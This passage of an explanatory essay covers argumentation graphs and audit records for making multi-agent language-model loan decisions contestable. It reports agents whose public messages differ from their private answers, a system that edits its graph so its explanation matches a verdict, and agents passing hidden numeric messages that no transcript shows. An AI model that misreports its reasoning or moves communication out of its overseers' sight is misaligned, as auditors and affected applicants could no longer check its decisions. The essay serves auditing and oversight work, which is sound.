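Rules of this kind come from formal argumentation, a field that represents disputes as graphs. Each statement is a node, and a link between two nodes means that one statement supports or attacks the other. Every node has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength independent of the other statements. A formula then adjusts each node's score for the strength of its supporters and attackers, starting with the outermost statements and ending with the claim being decided.

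Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, used a formula called DF-QuAD. If b is a node's base score, s the combined strength of its supporters and a that of its attackers, then

strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least a

strength = b − b(a − s) if a is larger

A graph for the loan might have three nodes. The claim "this loan should be approved" starts at 0.5, "the income is stable" supports it with a strength of 0.6, and "the collateral is weak" attacks it with a strength of 0.8. The claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4. If the program approves only loans that score above 0.5, it refuses this one.

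Suppose that a new valuation leads the lender to cut the attack from 0.8 to 0.5. The claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the program approves the loan. If the lender deletes the attack, the claim rises to 0.8. The collateral argument therefore changed the verdict, and showing this took two lines of arithmetic instead of hundreds of replays.

The strengths of several attacks combine as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, and the strengths of supporting arguments combine in the same way. If agent C repeats B's point about the collateral in new words, two attacks of strength 0.8 become one of 0.96, and the claim's strength falls from 0.4 to 0.32. The formula counts the same valuation twice, as Meng and colleagues' agents did with paraphrases.

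This graph also fails to enforce the lender's rule, which requires both stable income and sufficient collateral. If the income argument scored 0.9, it would outweigh the weak collateral, and the program would approve a loan that the rule forbids. The record would accurately explain the approval, even though it was a mistake. To prevent this, the lender would need a separate graph for each condition, and the program would approve the loan only if both conditions passed.

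### Argumentative language models

Freedman and colleagues used a single model in place of a panel. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then scores each argument from 0 to 100 per cent. The formula uses these scores to calculate the claim's strength, and the system calls the claim true if its strength exceeds 0.5. A larger version adds one argument for and one against each of the first two arguments, which makes seven statements including the claim.

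They proved that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and that raising the score of an argument against the claim never increases that strength. But the strength may not change at all, or may change too little to alter the verdict. In one of their examples, a user spots a fallacy in an attacking argument and cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects the verdict from false to true.

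They also tested the effect of the claim's own base score, setting it to a neutral 0.5 in some runs and having the model estimate it in others. With two arguments, the neutral start was less accurate in 21 of 22 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy was 61.0 per cent with the neutral start and 66.7 per cent with the model's estimate. Asking the model how confident it was in the claim, with no arguments, scored 66.4 per cent. The arguments may have corrected some verdicts and spoiled others, but adding them to the model's estimate raised average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

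In the paper's opening example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. For DF-QuAD to give that result, the claim must have started at about 0.71. The model's starting score already favoured "true", and the two arguments displayed as the explanation raised it by only 0.04.

Among later systems, *MArgE* (2025) merges arguments from several language models. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) lets users correct the arguments by editing the graph on screen and see how the verdict changes. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds "uncertain" as a third verdict.

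*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) makes the most useful change for a lender. Its system reads policy documents and builds a general graph for each possible decision, then fills in the graphs for each case. A correction to the general graph applies to every later case.

### Which argument was decisive?

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a discussion among several agents. A coordinating model called the orchestrator assigns each agent an area of expertise, and each agent answers the question without seeing the other answers. Every distinct answer becomes the centre of its own graph. The agents then argue for or against each answer, review each other's arguments, and reply to attacks on their own. The orchestrator scores every statement for relevance, evidence and logic, and the average of the three is the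 statement's base score. The system chooses the answer with the highest final strength.

To find the decisive arguments, the program deletes one link at a time and recalculates. Each deletion removes an argument and everything said in reply to it. The program reports which deletion changes the winning answer's strength the most, and which deletions would have made another answer win. In an invented example from the paper, the winner starts at 0.55 and ends at 0.71, while a rival starts at 0.72 and ends at 0.69. The discussion reversed their order, but the final margin is only 0.02, so a small change to either graph could reverse it again.

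Recalculation is exact and needs no further calls to a model. But it only gives the formula's result for the remaining statements, and the agents might have written something else if nobody had made the deleted argument. ARGORA's safeguard against double counting can also make recalculation differ from a fresh run, because the program discards an argument that is too similar to one it has already kept. Suppose B and C both write that the collateral is weak, and the program discards C's version. Deleting B's argument from the finished graph removes the point completely. In a fresh run without B's argument, the program would keep C's version, so the recalculation exaggerates how much the verdict depended on B.

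Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with three copies of GPT-4o-mini on seven benchmarks. On five, it beat a majority vote among three separate answers to a similar prompt. It tied on one and lost on one. The largest gain, from 82.4 to 88.2 per cent, was on questions about common misconceptions.

The agents gave conflicting answers to 635 of the 2,454 questions. Compared with choosing the answer that had the highest base score, using the graph replaced a wrong answer with a right one on 84 of these questions and a right answer with a wrong one on 56. On the other 495, the arguments made no difference to whether the verdict was correct. The formula also affected accuracy, since with the same arguments on graduate-level science questions, DF-QuAD scored 45.0 per cent and a different formula scored 48.0.

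One feature of ARGORA undermines its explanations. The orchestrator also acts as an ordinary judge, which reads the answers and a condensed transcript but not the graph. If the judge prefers a different answer with enough confidence, the program looks for a link whose deletion would make that answer win, and may delete it. The graph then matches the verdict because the program has edited it, so the explanation is post hoc by design. ARGORA does record each override in an automatic report, so a careful reader can find it. With DF-QuAD, the overrides changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point on any benchmark, so a lender could leave the feature out with little effect on accuracy.

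### What the graph guarantees

Freedman and colleagues compare their graphs to a decision tree, whose yes-or-no rules necessarily explain its output faithfully. The comparison is fair for the final calculation. But a language model writes the statements, determines which ones support which others and sets their base scores, and the graph doesn't show how it does this.

In the loan graph, the same two arguments lead to approval if the claim starts at 0.7, because 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.2 is 0.56. From that starting score, the loan is approved unless the attacks outweigh the support by more than about 0.29. The base score can therefore settle the verdict before the arguments are weighed, and it may reflect whatever the model has picked up from the file.

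Bias can enter in the same way. Suppose the model scores "the collateral is weak" at 0.8 for applicants from one district and 0.5 for applicants from another whose collateral is equally weak. The program refuses the first group and approves the second. The graph correctly traces the difference to the collateral score but does not include the district.

| Statement about the verdict | Does the graph guarantee it? |
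|---|---|
| The same statements, links and scores will give the same verdict | Yes |
| Strengthening an argument for approval will not weaken the case for approval | Yes, with DF-QuAD |
| Deleting this argument from the finished graph would reverse the verdict | Yes, if recalculation confirms it |
| The panel would have decided differently if nobody had made this argument | No; this takes a new run |
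| The argument got its score on its merits | No; the lender would have to change other details in the file and have the model score it again |
| The arguments are true and nothing important is missing | No; this takes outside evidence |

Scoring needs particular care because, as Jin and colleagues found, language models tend to give extreme scores and to rate most arguments at 0.8 or above. Extreme scores can make the links almost irrelevant. They therefore told the orchestrator to treat 0.5 as the normal score for an adequate argument and to expect most scores to fall between 0.3 and 0.7. A lender could go further and start every claim at 0.5, so that only the recorded arguments can change its score. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, this lowered accuracy by between five and six points on average.

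The guarantee no longer holds if a model makes the final decision. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes ArgCheck, which uses a graph to select acceptable evidence and then asks a model for its judgment. The graph explains which evidence the model received but not how the model used it. The lender also cannot assume that a judge model will weigh a debate as the formula would. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* found that models only partially reproduce such a formula's ranking of arguments, and that their performance depends heavily on debate length and model size.

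### Records that make an ordinary log testable

Many lenders will probably continue to use agents that talk freely and vote. They can still keep records that let an outsider test whether the transcript explains the verdict.

| Record | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt for every turn, including instructions and author labels | See exactly what each agent read, and that B had orders to object |
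| Each agent's answer before it read any messages | Check whether the verdict changed after the discussion began |
| Each agent's private answers | Check whether the agents stated something different for an audience |
| Model versions, settings and the saved state after each round, including the position of the random-number generator | Replay the discussion from any round |
| Verdicts from replays with each message removed, and from unedited replays | Estimate how much each message mattered |

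The last record is the most informative and takes the most computation. With three agents, the lender would replay the second round in four versions, one unedited and three that each omit a different opening message. At 100 replays per version and three model calls per replay, one application takes 1,200 calls. Removing one message at a time can miss a message's effect when another message is enough to produce the same verdict. Testing every combination of the three messages instead takes eight versions and 2,400 calls.

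A lender could reasonably do this for a random sample of applications and for those that applicants dispute. It should run the tests soon after the verdict, because the saved states are useless without the model, and the company that hosts the model may withdraw it before an appeal begins.

### A standard form for such records

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form, called a trace-audit card, for reporting part of this information. It covers panels in which the most confident agent speaks next. The developer must list the models, the number of agents and rounds, the rule that picks the speaker and what the speaker can see. The developer must also provide the exact prompts, or state that they are unavailable, and report several measurements with the number of cases behind each.

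One of these measurements revealed a mismatch that no reader of the log could see. Before each turn, every agent privately submits an answer and a confidence score. The program picks the agent with the highest score, and that agent writes a message for the others. In 4,181 mathematics discussions among three copies of gpt-oss-120b, the answer in the message differed from the agent's private answer in 20.4 per cent of 9,436 cases. When other models judged whether the answers matched, the figure was 26 to 27 per cent.

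In one discussion, three agents submitted 27, 24 and 30, all with a confidence of 78. The program broke the tie by picking the first agent, whose answer of 27 was correct. That agent then wrote a message concluding that the answer was 24. The panel recovered in the next round, but the first round's log contains only the wrong answer and doesn't show that the speaker had just submitted the right one.

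Of the answers that changed, 62.4 per cent matched nothing the speaker could see, whether from its peers, its own earlier messages or the panel's current answer, so the changes don't look like the public compliance that private-answer studies measure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the format may be responsible, because the agent gives only a bare answer in private but can work through the problem again in its message. The changes lowered the share of correct answers by 1.7 percentage points in these discussions but raised it by 0.9 to 12.2 points in three other combinations of model and subject.

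Choosing speakers by confidence did not reliably help either. When Gemma 4 31B agents discussed mathematics, the most confident agent had the right answer 36.2 per cent of the time, while a random choice among the valid answers would have been right 47.4 per cent of the time. The rule for choosing speakers affects everything that follows in a log, but it isn't stated in the messages.

The card describes a type of panel, so it would help a regulator compare products more than it would help an applicant contest a refusal. It has no field for saved states or for the effect of removing a message. The card that Jiang and colleagues completed themselves summarises the prompts instead of reproducing them, and they have not released the discussions or the code, so outsiders can't replay their panels. They acknowledge that holding agents to their private answers might not change final accuracy by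 the amounts they measured, because altering one message would change all the later ones. Measuring the actual effect would require new runs.

### Messages that are not text

All these records rest on the assumption that agents influence one another through words. Some newer systems pass the models' internal numbers between agents instead. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from diffusion language models, which start with blanked-out text and revise it over many passes instead of writing one word after another. Neither agent sees the other's text. While both are still revising, the sender compresses its internal state into four lists of 128 numbers, which the receiver takes in as part of its input.

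The researchers tested this on 1,000 science questions that each depend on two facts. Each agent received one of the facts, mixed with four irrelevant ones, and only the receiver's answer counted. They then replaced the hidden messages with ones produced for a different question and left everything else the same.

| Hidden messages | Receiver's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6 |
| Produced for this question, exchanged four times | 80.8 |
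| Produced for a different question | 46.8 |
| Produced for this question, exchanged once just before the answer | 87.8 |

The receiver was using the content of the messages. A message from another question did much worse than no message, but it should have worked about as well as the right one if messages helped only by giving the receiver more to compute with. The evidence was even clearer in an artificial task where the receiver knew which of ten table entries it needed and the sender had the table. The receiver was right 9.8 per cent of the time without messages and every time with them. When the researchers changed the relevant entry in the sender's table, the receiver gave the substituted answer every time.

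In such a system, a message that appears in no transcript can cause a decision. If the loan agents communicated this way, a model that wrote up their decision from the log would lack access to the cause, as did the hemisphere that spoke for P.S.

Gazzaev and colleagues had to retrain the channel for each new task, and they have not compared it with agents that exchange the same facts in text. Most of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed still pass messages as text. But Gazzaev and colleagues' experiment shows that an auditor can test a message without being able to read it. A lender whose agents exchanged numbers instead of text would have to save those numbers and give the auditor a way to swap them and rerun the decision.
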